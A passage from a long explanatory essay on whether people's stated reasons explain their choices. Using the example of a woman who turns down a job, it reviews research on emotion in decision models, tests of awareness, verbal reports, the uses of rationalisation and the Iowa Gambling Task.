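The times are in arbitrary units and leave out the time she needs to read the offer and press a key. Real data are messier, because the starting point can also vary from one trial to the next. Researchers therefore fit the model to the whole spread of response times, as *A Diffusion Model Analysis of Decision Biases Affecting Delayed Recognition* explains. They need many decisions for this, so they could not apply the method to Anna's one refusal.

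Globig, Witte and colleagues (2021), in *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions*, used the model to study anxiety. They analysed data from 83 people who watched televisions and telephones pass along a conveyor belt and judged which of the two the factory mostly made. Participants gained points in one type of factory and lost points in the other, whatever they answered, and earned extra points for correct answers. Before the task, the experimenters told 40 participants that they would later have to give a speech in front of judges.

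The calm participants showed some wishful thinking. Their drift rate was 0.63 in the factory that earned them points and 0.46 in the one that lost them points, and they identified the good factory correctly more often than the bad one (80 per cent against 72). Among the anxious participants, the drift rate was 0.55 in the good factory and 0.63 in the bad one, and accuracy was about the same for both (76 and 77 per cent). Starting points hardly differed between the groups. Anxiety about a speech removed this bias but did not make people more accurate overall.

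Globig and colleagues suggest that accepting bad news on weaker evidence may be useful in dangerous places. In a dark alley, it is safer to mistake a champagne cork for a gunshot than the reverse. Their experiment did not test this, because neither mistake was safer than the other in the factory game.

Emotional cues can also affect the starting point. In *The effect of anxiety and its interplay with social cues*, participants started closer to judging behaviour aggressive when an observer's face was neutral than when it was fearful. The difference was larger when participants were under threat.

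### Feeling worse than expected

The *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward a person gets and the reward they expected, is central to theories of learning. Heffner, Son and FeldmanHall (2021), in *Emotion Prediction Errors Guide Socially Adaptive Behavior*, asked whether the difference between how people feel and how they expected to feel also affects choice. Across four experiments, 1,016 people played the Ultimatum Game or a variant of it. In each round they predicted the offer and marked on a grid how pleasant and how aroused they expected to feel. Then they saw the offer, marked how they felt, and chose what to do. A player who expects 40 cents and is offered 10 has a reward prediction error of −30 cents. If she expected to be content and is annoyed, her emotion prediction error is also negative.

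Both kinds of error predicted whether people would punish an unfair partner. In the first two experiments, feeling worse than expected was the stronger predictor. In the third, where the experimenters could offer pairs of options that paid the participant the same amount, neither error was clearly the better predictor. In the fourth, emotion errors were again the stronger predictor among people without signs of depression, while those with significant symptoms relied more on reward errors. When the researchers ignored expectations, the size of the offer predicted punishment better than the feeling did.

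These results suggest that feelings carry information about a choice that the money alone does not. But the researchers measured feelings rather than manipulating them. Participants reported their feelings after seeing the offer, so some may have reported feeling bad partly because they were already inclined to reject it.

The evidence since then is mixed. Xu, Zhang and colleagues scanned 43 people playing the Ultimatum Game and found that errors in predicting reward affected punishment more than errors in predicting emotion (*Distinct neural computations scale the violation of expected reward and emotion*, 2025). Heffner, Frömer and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp and found partly separate signals for the two kinds of error (*Separable neural signals for reward and emotion prediction errors*, 2025).

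In *Emotion and prediction errors*, a commentary on the scalp recordings, Vollberg, Stussi and colleagues (2025) asked whether the error matters at all. When the analysis included both how people felt and how far this differed from what they had expected, only how they felt predicted their choices. For money, both the amount and the error predicted choices. People may simply act on how they feel, or the reported feeling may already include the surprise, since an unexpected insult hurts more than an expected one. Vollberg and colleagues also note that errors in arousal explained nothing further.

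### What counts as emotion

The grid also places fear and anger close together, because both are unpleasant and intense, and so doesn't show the differences in certainty and control that appraisal theories emphasise. FeldmanHall and Heffner used grid ratings to estimate which emotions people felt when they punished unfairness, and concluded that disappointment and sadness were likelier motives than anger. They would have missed this if they had asked only about anger, though measuring appraisals might have led them to divide up the emotions differently again.

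Volz and Hertwig's criticism applies to this view too: despite an "emotions revolution" in the study of decisions, the concepts often remain vague and theory has made disappointingly little progress. They recommend using the finer distinctions that behavioural researchers have already drawn, and linking emotions to specific quantities in existing models of choice, as Globig and colleagues did with the drift rate. Ten years later, in *The role of emotion in economic decision making*, Zhang, Kipkirui and colleagues (2026) were still proposing ways to distinguish types of emotion in such models.

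Volz and Hertwig also argue that how reasonable an emotion's influence is depends on how well the emotion fits the environment, so no emotion is rational or irrational in itself. Anna's unease was a good guide if managers who won't say why people left tend to be bad to work for, and if the unease came from the interview rather than the quarrel at breakfast.

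## The view that conscious reasons do much of the work they seem to do

Anna may have declined the job simply because the commute was forty minutes each way. That is an ordinary reason, and her friend doubts it only because Anna also felt uneasy. Some psychologists think their colleagues have been too quick to doubt such reasons. They accept that people sometimes misreport their reasons, but don't think the experiments show that this is normal. They attribute many of the best-known results to poor questioning, or to effects that other researchers could not reproduce.

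### What a fair test of awareness requires

In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) reviewed several areas of research and found little convincing evidence that unconscious influences affect decisions. Researchers in these areas usually call an influence unconscious if it affects people's choices but nobody mentions it when asked. But people may also fail to mention an influence because the question was vague, came too late or was about the wrong thing. Newell and Shanks therefore set four conditions that the questioning should meet.

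*Reliability* means that nothing should distort the answers unless it also affected the choice. In a study by Hassin and colleagues, flashing the Israeli flag for 16 milliseconds changed people's answers to political questions and their later votes. To check that nobody had seen the flag, the researchers asked participants to tell it from a scrambled version, and participants did no better than chance. But someone who half-saw a flag might cautiously answer "scrambled". People also lose motivation when a test is nearly impossible. When Pratte and Rouder mixed in easier images to keep people trying, people got better at identifying the faint ones.

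*Relevance* means asking about the information people actually used. Newell and Shanks think the stockings experiment fails this test. Participants looked at the four identical pairs from left to right. If they compared each pair with the one before and preferred the later pair unless it was worse, they would always choose the rightmost pair, but they would be correct to say that they had judged by quality. If this is what happened, most participants resembled Bortolotti's Sylvia more than her Roberto. But the experimenters did not ask whether people had compared the pairs this way. The rule also favours the later pair when quality is equal, so a person who mentions only quality has left out what broke the tie.

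*Immediacy* means asking people about a choice while they make it, if that doesn't disturb it, or as soon as possible afterwards. Evans and colleagues had people learn to predict which job candidates would be suitable from a set of ability tests, some of them irrelevant. After 80 to 100 rounds with feedback, participants made 40 more predictions without feedback before rating the relevance of each test. They did this for three different jobs in one session, with the tests labelled by the same letters each time. Their ratings were poor, which the researchers took as evidence of unconscious learning, but participants could easily have forgotten or mixed up the tests. Lagnado and colleagues instead asked people in a similar task to rate how much they relied on each cue every time they made a prediction. These ratings correlated strongly with the cues' actual influence, and asking for them did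 not change how accurately people predicted.

*Sensitivity* means giving people the best chance of retrieving what they know. In 1996 Bargh and colleagues reported that people walked more slowly down a corridor after reading sentences with words related to old age. When they questioned 19 participants about the words, the purpose of the study and possible influences on their behaviour, only one showed any awareness of the old-age link. Doyen and colleagues used a more sensitive test, asking people to choose among four pictures of different kinds of people, one of them elderly. People who had read the old-age words showed more awareness of the theme than people who had not. Doyen and colleagues also failed to reproduce the slower walking, as did two other teams. Newell and Shanks make a similar criticism of the Iowa Gambling Task, in which Maia and McClelland found much earlier signs of knowledge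 by asking more specific questions.

### Experts and car buyers

Experts, too, have appeared to know themselves better when asked better questions. In one study, 13 stockbrokers stated how much weight they gave each of eight facts when choosing stocks. Their answers correlated only 0.34 with the weights researchers inferred from their choices.

Harries and colleagues studied doctors who had decided whether to prescribe drugs, such as ones that lower blood fats, for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts. One showed how much weight that doctor had given each piece of patient information, as inferred from their decisions, and the rest showed the same for other doctors. The doctors picked the three charts they thought were closest to their own approach. Their own chart was among the three 48 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

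So the doctors knew something about how they had decided, although about half of them failed to recognise their own chart. In similar studies, the weights inferred from people's choices almost always predicted their other judgements better than the weights they stated. Newell and Shanks think this is partly because people state their weights only once, while researchers infer weights from a long series of decisions.

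They are more dismissive of the claim that people decide better when they stop thinking. Dijksterhuis and colleagues gave people a long list of facts about several cars, then had them either think about the choice for a few minutes or do a distracting task. Sixty per cent of the distracted participants chose the best car, compared with 25 per cent of those who deliberated.

To credit unconscious thought with this, researchers also have to show that distracted people do better than people who choose immediately, and few experiments have shown both. Acker analysed 17 data sets and found little evidence of an advantage, with the largest effects in the smallest samples. Payne and colleagues found that people who could deliberate for as long as they liked did just as well as the distracted group. The original experimenters had also given cup holders as much weight as fuel economy when deciding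 which car was best. Newell and Shanks acknowledge that these objections don't easily explain a result from Usher and colleagues, who inserted several short periods of distraction or deliberation while people were still receiving the facts and found that distraction kept a small advantage.

### The replies to Newell and Shanks

Several commentators accepted Newell and Shanks's criticism of the tests but rejected their conclusion. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Why decision making may not require awareness*, agreed that researchers had not established an "intelligent cognitive unconscious", but worried that readers would infer that unconscious influences do not exist. Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014), in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, also welcomed the advice on method but thought the scepticism was unwarranted. Others accused Newell and Shanks of choosing their studies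 selectively.

Sher and Winkielman (2014) agreed that awareness measures are often poor. They pointed out that these experiments compare what people know with what they know about their own knowledge. Anna could be aware that the interviewer dodged a question without realising that this influenced her.

In *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition*, Uhlmann discussed the difficulty of inferring that people were unaware from a failure to find awareness. Newell and Shanks agree that such results are ambiguous and that researchers should also look for other kinds of evidence. But a test too weak to show that people were unaware does not show that they were aware either. Discrediting the flag experiment removes some support for unconscious influence, but it doesn't establish that voters acted on their stated reasons. The studies by Lagnado and Harries are more useful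 to this view because they found knowledge that people did have. In their response, *The primacy of conscious decision making*, Shanks and Newell (2014) described their target as the common belief that unconscious influences *often* bias decisions.

The dispute is partly about which cause a person should report. Newell and Shanks imagine someone who orders spinach because she thinks it is healthy, having forgotten that her mother told her so years ago. They think "because it's healthy" correctly explains her choice, since that belief led to it. By the same standard, if Anna's unease made her dwell on the commute, and she then declined because of the commute, she told her friend the truth. Haidt could accept the same sequence of events and still say that her unease determined her decision.

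### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

Long before this exchange, Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) proposed a theory of when people can report their thoughts. Short-term memory holds the few items, perhaps four, that a person has most recently attended to. Some of these pass into long-term memory, though the person may not be able to retrieve them later. People can therefore report what they are attending to now and some of what they attended to earlier. If they are asked about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer.

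Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head can report that 7 times 45 made 315 and that they carried a 3, but someone adding 3 and 4 can report only the answer, because they retrieve it in one step. As practice makes a longer procedure automatic, its intermediate steps stop passing through short-term memory, so an expert may be less able than a beginner to describe them.

When people *think aloud*, they say whatever they are already thinking, without explaining it. Ericsson and Simon predicted that this might slow them slightly but would not change the course of their thoughts. Asking people to explain themselves does change it, because they have to consider things they would otherwise have ignored. Asking afterwards how they generally did a task is worse still, since they may answer from their ideas about how one ought to do it. Ericsson and Simon used this to explain the inaccurate reports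 Nisbett and Wilson had collected. They were still defending the distinction years later, in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (1998).

Research partly supports thinking aloud as a way to study how people make decisions. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people revealed more about the steps of a decision when they spoke during it than afterwards. But in other tests, thinking aloud sometimes changed people's answers, including their choices between gambles.

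On this theory, Anna's friend asked a bad question at a bad time. The friend should have sat with her as she read the offer and asked her to say whatever came into her head. If Anna had then muttered "forty minutes each way", her friend would know that the commute was on her mind before she declined. Her friend still wouldn't know whether it was why she declined, because people can think of a consideration without acting on it.

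The theory also implies that people will be bad at reporting some effects of emotion. Ericsson and Simon list emotions, along with loud noises and sudden movements, among the things that interrupt attention. A person can often report what they were thinking before and after an interruption, but not the process that diverted their attention. Anna might remember comparing salaries and then worrying about the journey, without knowing that unease had caused the shift.

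### Emotion as feedback

Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2007), in *How Emotion Shapes Behavior*, question whether emotions usually cause actions directly, as when people say that fear makes them run or anger makes them fight. They distinguish a full emotion, which is conscious and builds slowly, from a quick twinge of liking or disliking. Someone who meets a tiger in a meadow has no time to wait until her heart pounds and she recognises that she is afraid. In their account, a twinge makes her run almost at once, and the fear develops later and teaches her to avoid the meadow. This distinction might also reconcile Zajonc with the appraisal theorists, since he studied faint likings and they mostly studied full emotions.

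Baumeister and colleagues' main example is guilt. Suppose a man lets down a friend. His guilt makes him go over what he did and how he could have acted differently, and he resolves to do better. The next time he is tempted, he feels a twinge of guilt, expects to feel worse if he goes ahead, and decides against it. The twinge is much like one of Damasio's somatic markers, but they give conscious reflection a larger role than Damasio does, because they think it turns the emotion into a lesson. They also think people choose largely by the emotions they *anticipate*.

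Experimenters can separate this theory from direct causation by changing what people expect to feel while leaving their current mood alone. Sad people, for example, are often more helpful. If sadness directly causes helping, they should help whether or not they expect helping to cheer them up, but if they help in order to feel better, they should stop when they believe that their mood cannot change. Manucia, Baumann and Cialdini gave some participants a placebo and told them that it would keep their mood from changing for about an hour. Sad people who did not believe this about their mood helped more than people in a neutral mood, while those who did believe it helped least. Similar methods also eliminated the tendency of sad people to eat more cookies, of upset people to put off work, and of insulted people to become more aggressive.

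These experiments suggest that people often act to improve their mood. But the mood still affected the choice, because without it there would have been nothing to improve. People who believe they will be miserable for the next hour might also have other reasons not to help. A stronger test would separately vary how people feel now and how they expect each option to make them feel, then compare the effects.

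A later meta-analysis, *How Often Does Currently Felt Emotion Predict Social Behavior and Judgment?*, counted how often tests of each theory had succeeded. Only 22 per cent of the tests of direct causation were statistically significant, compared with 87 per cent of the tests of anticipated emotion. That favours the feedback theory, but researchers had rarely tested anticipated emotion, and these counts don't measure the size of the effects. By the usual standard, about 5 per cent of tests would be significant even if current emotion had no effect, so 22 per cent suggests that it sometimes does.

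### Is rationalisation rare?

Cushman wrote that people "rationalize all the time". In *Rationalization is rare, reasoning is pervasive*, Dahl and Waltzer (2020) replied that his evidence does not support this. One of his examples was a study in which people rated holiday destinations on a six-point scale. The experimenters then told them, falsely, that they had chosen one of two places they had rated equally. Their ratings of the "chosen" place rose by an average of 0.08 points. Cushman called such changes "gross errors", but Dahl and Waltzer pointed out that 5.00 and 5.08 represent practically the same attitude. The experimenters also did not show that participants had invented any beliefs or desires to explain the change.

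Cushman also cited pregnant and nursing women in Fiji who avoid certain foods. He thought they were following a norm without knowing that the foods were risky. But in interviews, most of the women said that the foods could harm their babies.

Dahl and Waltzer's own evidence comes from moral judgement. In one of their studies, 81 per cent of participants said it would be wrong to push a man to his death to save five others. Nearly half of these gave as a reason that he had nothing to do with the situation. In the next study the man had tried to kill the five, and only 27 per cent objected to pushing him. So people in the first study had cited a factor that changed verdicts in the next.

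This is better evidence than a plausible explanation, but it is still compatible with Haidt's model, because people may feel differently about killing a would-be murderer before they reason about it. Dahl and Waltzer also define reasoning broadly, as forming beliefs or decisions in line with considerations one can state and endorse. Under this definition, a quick intuitive verdict may count as reasoning if it fits the person's principles, which makes reasoning easier to find.

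Another reply, *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, likewise objected that Cushman had overstated the case. Cushman had already allowed in his original article that several influences usually combine to produce an adult's behaviour, so people could rationalise the part due to habit or instinct even when they also had reasons. In his response to the commentaries, he accepted that there are at least two kinds of rationalisation, one that improves people's beliefs and desires and one that serves to make people look good. He also extended his theory to rationalising before an act. These changes broaden what counts as rationalisation, but they do not establish how often it happens.

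### What the view concedes

Dahl and Waltzer expect rationalisation to be most common when people struggle to choose between similar options. Anna may have faced such a choice, if the new job was only slightly better or worse than her old one. Baumeister and colleagues accept that strong emotion sometimes bypasses deliberation and leads people to take foolish risks. But in one experiment, angry people stopped taking such risks when they had to spend half a minute listing the pros and cons.

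Newell and Shanks accept that people often decide quickly and well without any reasoning they could report. They explain this as recognition, as when someone sees dark clouds, remembers that these mean rain, and takes a coat. They also accept that thinking too much can make a choice worse.

They expect the best evidence of unconscious influence to come from experiments that draw people's attention away from what the researchers are testing. In one that they find promising, Richardson and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they considered questions such as "Is murder sometimes justifiable?" Once people had looked at either the "yes" or the "no" button for half a second, both buttons vanished and they had to answer immediately. They were about 10 per cent more likely to say yes if they had been looking at "yes". If influences like this are the ones people miss, Anna is more likely to be right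 about the commute than about the effect of a quarrel at breakfast.

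## The view that rationalisation is useful

If Anna's friend is right that the commute played no part in her decision, her answer was mistaken, but it may have done her some good. Cushman thinks that people who invent reasons for their actions and come to believe them usually end up with better beliefs and desires than they had before.

### What people can learn from their own actions

His argument has four steps.

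1. Reasoning is only one influence on behaviour. People also act from instinct, from habit, and from norms they have picked up by copying others. None of these works by comparing outcomes with desires.
2. These influences are still good guides on the whole, because evolution shaped people's instincts, rewards shaped their habits, and generations of trial and error shaped their norms. They reflect facts about the world that a person may not hold as beliefs.
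3. After acting, a person can work out what beliefs and desires would have made the act reasonable.
4. If she adopts those beliefs and desires, she can use the information in her later reasoning.

For example, a woman recoils from a snake by instinct, without knowing that many snakes are venomous. Trying to make sense of her reaction, she concludes that snakes are dangerous. Her instinct already kept her away from snakes, but the belief also lets her warn her children or check a woodpile before reaching in. Instincts and habits are quick but inflexible, while reasoning is slower but works better in new situations. Cushman calls this transfer of information between systems *representational exchange*. Information can also pass from reasoning to habit, as when a skier rehearses a course in her head until she can ski it without thinking.

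Habits are a harder case, because people form them from the same experience that informs their beliefs. Cushman replies that people forget, or never notice, much of what trained a habit. They may know they liked a restaurant but not remember what they ate. A habit can also reflect the value of an intermediate step. A tennis player may rush to the net after serving because this has won her points. If she works out that it catches her opponent off balance, she can use it as a tactic when she plans.

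### A useful fiction

In the 1960s the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people infer their own attitudes from their behaviour, much as an observer would. On his account, as on Carruthers's, people are trying to find out what they think, and may get it wrong. Cushman argues that an instinctive act may have no belief behind it. The woman did not secretly believe that snakes were dangerous. If she says she recoiled because she knew they bite, she is wrong about why she recoiled, but snakes do bite. This is why Cushman calls rationalisation a "useful fiction". In his view, someone who asks why she did such a thing is really working out what facts would have made it worth doing.

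An explanation that is false when first given may be true of later actions. In *Rationalization and the status of folk psychology*, Roskies (2020) points out that beliefs people adopt when they rationalise can cause what they do later. If Anna invents the commute as her reason for refusing one job, then comes to dislike long journeys and turns down another distant job because of that, the same explanation will be true of the second refusal.

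### The inference in numbers

Cushman describes the inference with Bayes' rule, which Poldrack also used for brain scans. With ∝ meaning "is proportional to", the rule is

P(belief | act) ∝ P(act | belief) × P(belief)

So a person should favour beliefs that would have made the act likely and were plausible to begin with. The belief that snakes shoot crossbows would explain recoiling from a snake, but it is implausible. Cushman claims only that simpler mental processes may approximate this arithmetic, not that people do it.

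Suppose Maya returns to a street where she used to work and walks into a café without thinking. She remembers nothing about it, so before going in she would have put the probability that it is good at 0.5. Because rewards strengthen habits, her habit would take her there with probability 0.8 if the café is good and 0.3 if it is not. Having gone in, she should believe that it is good with probability

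(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.73

Maya does not need to know that she has a habit. She could assume that she went in for a reason, and that she would do so with probability 0.8 if she thought the café was good and 0.3 if she did not. This assumption is false, but it also gives 0.73, because her habit depends on quality in the same way as a reasoned choice would.

Now suppose Maya has only ever gone to the café because it is beside her bus stop, and her habit would take her there with probability 0.55 whether the café is good or bad. Her visit is then no evidence of quality, so her probability that the café is good should stay at 0.5. If she still treats the visit as a reasoned choice, she raises that probability to 0.73 without justification. If she thinks her habit was equally likely to depend on quality or on the bus stop, she should settle halfway, at about 0.61.

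Cushman expects people to make some allowance for this. Someone who jumps away from a rubber snake will probably decide that the reflex misfired, not that rubber snakes are dangerous. But she can only decide this if she recognises that she acted on reflex, and then she can no longer treat the jump as reasoned. The fiction that an act was reasoned is therefore safe only if people can tell when to drop it, and Cushman leaves open how they do so.

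*Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy* (Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka, 2020) raises a related problem. A man walking his dog takes the road instead of the river path, for no reason he knows of, and decides that he must be afraid of the river. The next day the original impulse is as strong as before, and he now has the fear as well. The fear doesn't fully account for his avoidance, so he rationalises again and becomes more afraid. With the café's numbers, his belief that the path is dangerous would rise from 0.5 to 0.73 after one walk, 0.88 after two and 0.95 after three, although the same impulse produced all three walks and he should have counted it only once. Maya will at least taste the coffee, but he never goes to the river, so he never finds out that it is safe.

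Anna's case shows another way to go wrong. A forty-minute commute is a plausible reason to refuse a job, so she could easily infer that it was her reason. But if her unease came from the interviewer's evasions, she has learned the wrong lesson. She may avoid long journeys from now on and accept an offer from an equally evasive manager nearby. She would do better to examine the feeling. In *Rationalization of emotion is also rational*, Railton (2020) argues that a feeling combines several kinds of information, which people have to separate before they can use it. Someone who feels uneasy with another person can ask whether the cause is the other person, themselves or the situation. Cushman accepts this as an extension of his theory.

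### Other things rationalisation might be for

Altay and Mercier (2020), in *Rationalizations primarily serve reputation management, not decision making*, agree with Cushman that rationalisation evolved because it was useful, but think its main use is to make people look good. They argue that if it evolved to improve decisions, it should work much the same way with or without an audience, and should not generally produce false beliefs. They cite experiments on cognitive dissonance in which people rationalised less when their actions were private. They also cite a study by Briley and colleagues, who asked some people to justify their choices between products. This made participants in Hong Kong more likely to choose a compromise option and participants in the United States less likely to, in line with what each culture values. The study shows that people choose what they can defend, but it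 is weaker evidence about reasons invented afterwards, because these participants knew they would have to give reasons.

This account has to explain why people later act on reasons they gave only to impress others. Altay and Mercier argue that giving a reason commits the speaker to it. If Anna tells everyone that forty minutes is too far to travel and then takes a job fifty minutes away, she will look insincere.

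Stanford and colleagues think the main benefit of rationalisation is being predictable. People whose beliefs, desires and actions fit together are easier to cooperate with, so others prefer them as partners, even if their beliefs are somewhat less accurate as a result. In an earlier study, they found that people thought a child left alone was in more danger if the parent had gone to meet a lover than if the parent had gone to work, though the child's circumstances were identical. Participants had made their factual beliefs fit their moral judgement. However, the participants were judging someone else's behaviour, and the study did not test whether adjusting their beliefs made them more attractive partners.

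Cushman welcomes some of these social benefits as additions to his theory. He points out that a reason is often more useful to a listener than an instruction. A listener with a peanut allergy may come to harm if a friend says "eat these cookies", but will know to refuse if the friend says "I eat these because I love the peanuts in them".

Rationalising might also protect people from discouragement. Quilty-Dunn (2020), in *Rationalization is irrational and self-serving, but useful*, argues that people change their beliefs to keep seeing themselves as good, competent and stable, because an accurate view of their failings might leave them depressed and unmotivated. He cites a study in which men became more committed to eating meat after watching a video about the suffering of farm animals. The video gave them little reason to think better of eating meat, so they may have been defending their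 image of themselves.

Philosophers have made a more limited case for confabulation, without claiming that it evolved for a purpose. Bortolotti accepts that it has drawbacks. Roberto, who said his stockings were the brightest, now has a false belief about them as well as a wrong explanation of his choice. But he could not have given the right explanation, because he did not know that position had influenced him, so his realistic alternative was to give none. Bortolotti argues that giving an explanation helps people to see themselves as competent and largely coherent agents. This benefits Roberto, though a worse explanation might benefit him just as much.

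Jesse Summers, in *Post hoc ergo propter hoc* (2017), emphasises that people who rationalise are sincere. Someone who sincerely offers a reason is under pressure to be consistent with it, and so has to consider whether it is a good one. If Anna's friend points out that she already travels fifty minutes to her current job, Anna may realise that she doesn't mind commuting and look for a better reason. On this argument, a false explanation can help a person work out which reasons to act on in future, provided they are willing to give it up.

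### Where it fails and what it excuses

Cushman claims only that rationalising is useful on average. In *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions*, Weinberg and Weinberg (2020) doubt that even this is true in much of modern life. People who drive to work every day soon find out when a habit is wrong, but they get few chances to learn from choosing a degree, a spouse or a pension. Suppose a young worker unknowingly copies her older colleagues by saving little, then invents a reason why saving is unnecessary. Her colleagues may have a much more generous pension scheme than she does. If she knew she was copying them, she could check for such differences, but her invented reason keeps her from seeing that she needs to.

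Cushman concedes that instincts and norms go out of date faster than they used to, and that a balance between reasoning and intuition fixed by evolution is unlikely to be the best one now. He suggests that people may adjust the balance by trusting whichever has been more reliable. He also defends inherited practices by comparing an apprentice baker who follows a recipe with a child who tries to work out how to make bread alone. The apprentice will certainly make better bread, but this supports following norms, which the apprentice can do without inventing a reason for each step in the recipe.

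Critics also object that people use rationalisation to excuse harm. Brody and Costa (2020), in *Rationalization is a suboptimal defense mechanism associated with clinical and forensic problems*, cite studies linking it to shoplifting, child abuse and genocide. These links do not show that rationalising causes crime, since people who commit crimes have more to excuse.

*Rationalization in the pejorative sense*, by Ellis and Schwitzgebel, describes how rationalisation could contribute to a decision. A cashier gives Dana $20 in change instead of $1. She tells herself that he should be more careful, and that he once sold her a damp newspaper, so keeping the money is fair. Without an excuse, she might have given it back. Arguing with her may not help, because if someone refutes her reason, she can find another.

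In response, Cushman compares rationalisation to a kitchen knife, dangerous in a fight but useful for cooking. He notes that researchers have mostly looked for bad effects, and asks whether people who rationalise acts of charity become more generous. He came to accept that there are two kinds of rationalisation. He classes cases like Dana's as *self-serving* and applies his theory only to the *self-benefitting* kind. He also accepts that a belief can be useful in evolutionary terms and still be morally wrong.

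This distinction answers the charge that he overlooked the harm, but it makes his claim about averages harder to assess. He separates the two kinds by their function, and allows that either can turn out well or badly and that both may use the same mental process. Critics therefore cannot refute him with more cases like Dana's, but he needs evidence that the kind meant to benefit the person rationalising occurs and is common enough to matter.

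*Rational rationalization and System 2* (De Neys, 2020) describes work on a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. Some people get this right at once but struggle to say why until they have had time to think. They are finding good reasons for a correct intuition, as Cushman's theory requires. This does not show that having the reasons improves their later decisions.

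### What would favour one function over another

Rationalisation could serve several of these functions, but they lead to different predictions.

| Proposed function | Findings that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Improving later reasoning (Cushman) | People draw stronger conclusions from acts that come from reliable habits, and plan better afterwards |
| Managing reputation (Altay and Mercier) | People's reasons change with the audience, and they seldom invent any for acts that will stay secret |
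| Being predictable (Stanford and colleagues) | People who rationalise behave more consistently, and others prefer to work with them, even if their beliefs become less accurate |
| Protecting motivation (Quilty-Dunn) | People rationalise most when an act threatens their self-image, and lose motivation if they cannot |

In *Rationalization: Why, when, and what for?*, Saxe and Nettle (2020) suggest testing Cushman's theory directly. If he is right, training people to rationalise should improve their planning, and preventing them from rationalising should worsen it. They add that going over past actions too much is associated with depression and anxiety, so the benefit probably has a limit.

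Existing experiments are poorly suited to separating these functions. In the holiday study that Dahl and Waltzer criticised for its tiny effect, the "choice" was random, so participants had nothing to learn from it. Cushman says this is why they changed their ratings so little, and expects larger changes when people feel a real pull towards one option. But the effect would also be small if rationalisation were weak.

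A better experiment would train two groups in the same habit, rewarding one group for good choices and the other at random. Once participants had forgotten the details, the experimenters would ask some of them in private, and others in front of an audience, what they believed about the options. The type of training should affect their answers more than the audience does if rationalisation is for learning, and less if it is for reputation.

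There is some evidence that invented reasons affect later judgements. *Quantifying the prevalence and adaptiveness of behavioral rationalizations* (Tierney and Uhlmann, 2020) describes an experiment on whether it is right to sacrifice some people to save others. The race of the victims influenced which moral principle participants endorsed, and participants then applied the same principle to a second dilemma with victims of another race, much as Cushman's theory predicts. However, racial bias had led them to that principle.

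## Do bodily feelings steer choice before people know why?

If Anna's unease steered her away from the job, it may have done so before she knew what was wrong. The best-known evidence that this can happen comes from a card game in which players seemed to sweat before choosing from bad decks, even though they could not yet say which decks were bad.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Elliot passed the standard tests of reasoning and memory but ran his life badly, so researchers at the University of Iowa looked for a test that he would fail. They devised a card game, now called the *Iowa Gambling Task*, in which a player borrows $2,000 in play money and turns over cards one at a time from any of four decks. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. The game ends after 100 cards, but players don't know this in advance.

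| Deck | Pays per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, compared 44 healthy people with six patients who had ventromedial damage like Elliot's. The healthy players tried all the decks, favoured A and B for a while, and then moved to C and D. Nine patients with damage elsewhere in the brain did the same. The ventromedial patients kept going back to A and B. Elliot did no better when he played again a month later, the next day, and six months after that.

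The researchers had picked these patients partly because they had a record of bad decisions, so the study could not show how often such damage impairs people's play. Gläscher, Adolphs and colleagues (2012), in *Lesion mapping of cognitive control and value-based decision making*, studied a much larger sample of 344 patients with damage in various parts of the brain, though not every patient took every test. Of the five tests they analysed, only the Iowa task was linked to damage in the ventromedial region, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. The more a patient's injury overlapped with this region, the worse they played (r = −0.37), and the overlap accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in scores. Damage to several other frontal areas also lowered scores. Ventromedial damage therefore probably makes people play worse, but these results don't show that the patients have lost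 a bodily signal.

### Sweating before a hunch

The Iowa researchers looked for such a signal by measuring skin conductance in seven patients and 12 healthy people as they played, and reported the results in *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996). Both groups responded after winning or losing money. The healthy players also began to respond in the seconds before they took a card, more strongly when it came from decks A and B. The patients did not develop these anticipatory responses.

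The next experiment, *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), added questions about what players knew. The experimenters interrupted ten healthy people and six patients after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask for everything they knew about the game and how they felt about it. The experimenters used the answers to divide the game into four stages. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) gives the average point at which healthy players entered each stage.

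| Stage | Began at about | What the player knew |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-punishment | Card 1 | Had not yet lost any money |
| Pre-hunch | Card 10 | Had lost money but had no idea what was going on |
| Hunch | Card 50 | Suspected that some decks were worse than others |
| Conceptual | Card 80 | Was confident which decks were good and which were bad |

Healthy players seemed to develop anticipatory responses and start preferring the good decks during the pre-hunch stage. Three of the ten never reached the conceptual stage but still played well. Three of the six patients reached it but kept choosing from the bad decks. The researchers concluded that an unconscious bias guides people's choices before conscious knowledge does, and that patients without this bias choose badly even when they have that knowledge.

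### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that such broad questions had missed much of what players knew. They put the original questions to 20 students and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire at the same points in the game. It asked players to rate each deck, and to name the deck they would pick if they had to stay with it. It also asked how much each deck paid, how often it carried a penalty, and how large the average penalty was. From these last three answers the researchers could calculate the result that a player ought to expect:

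expected result per card = payment − (penalties in ten cards / 10) × average penalty

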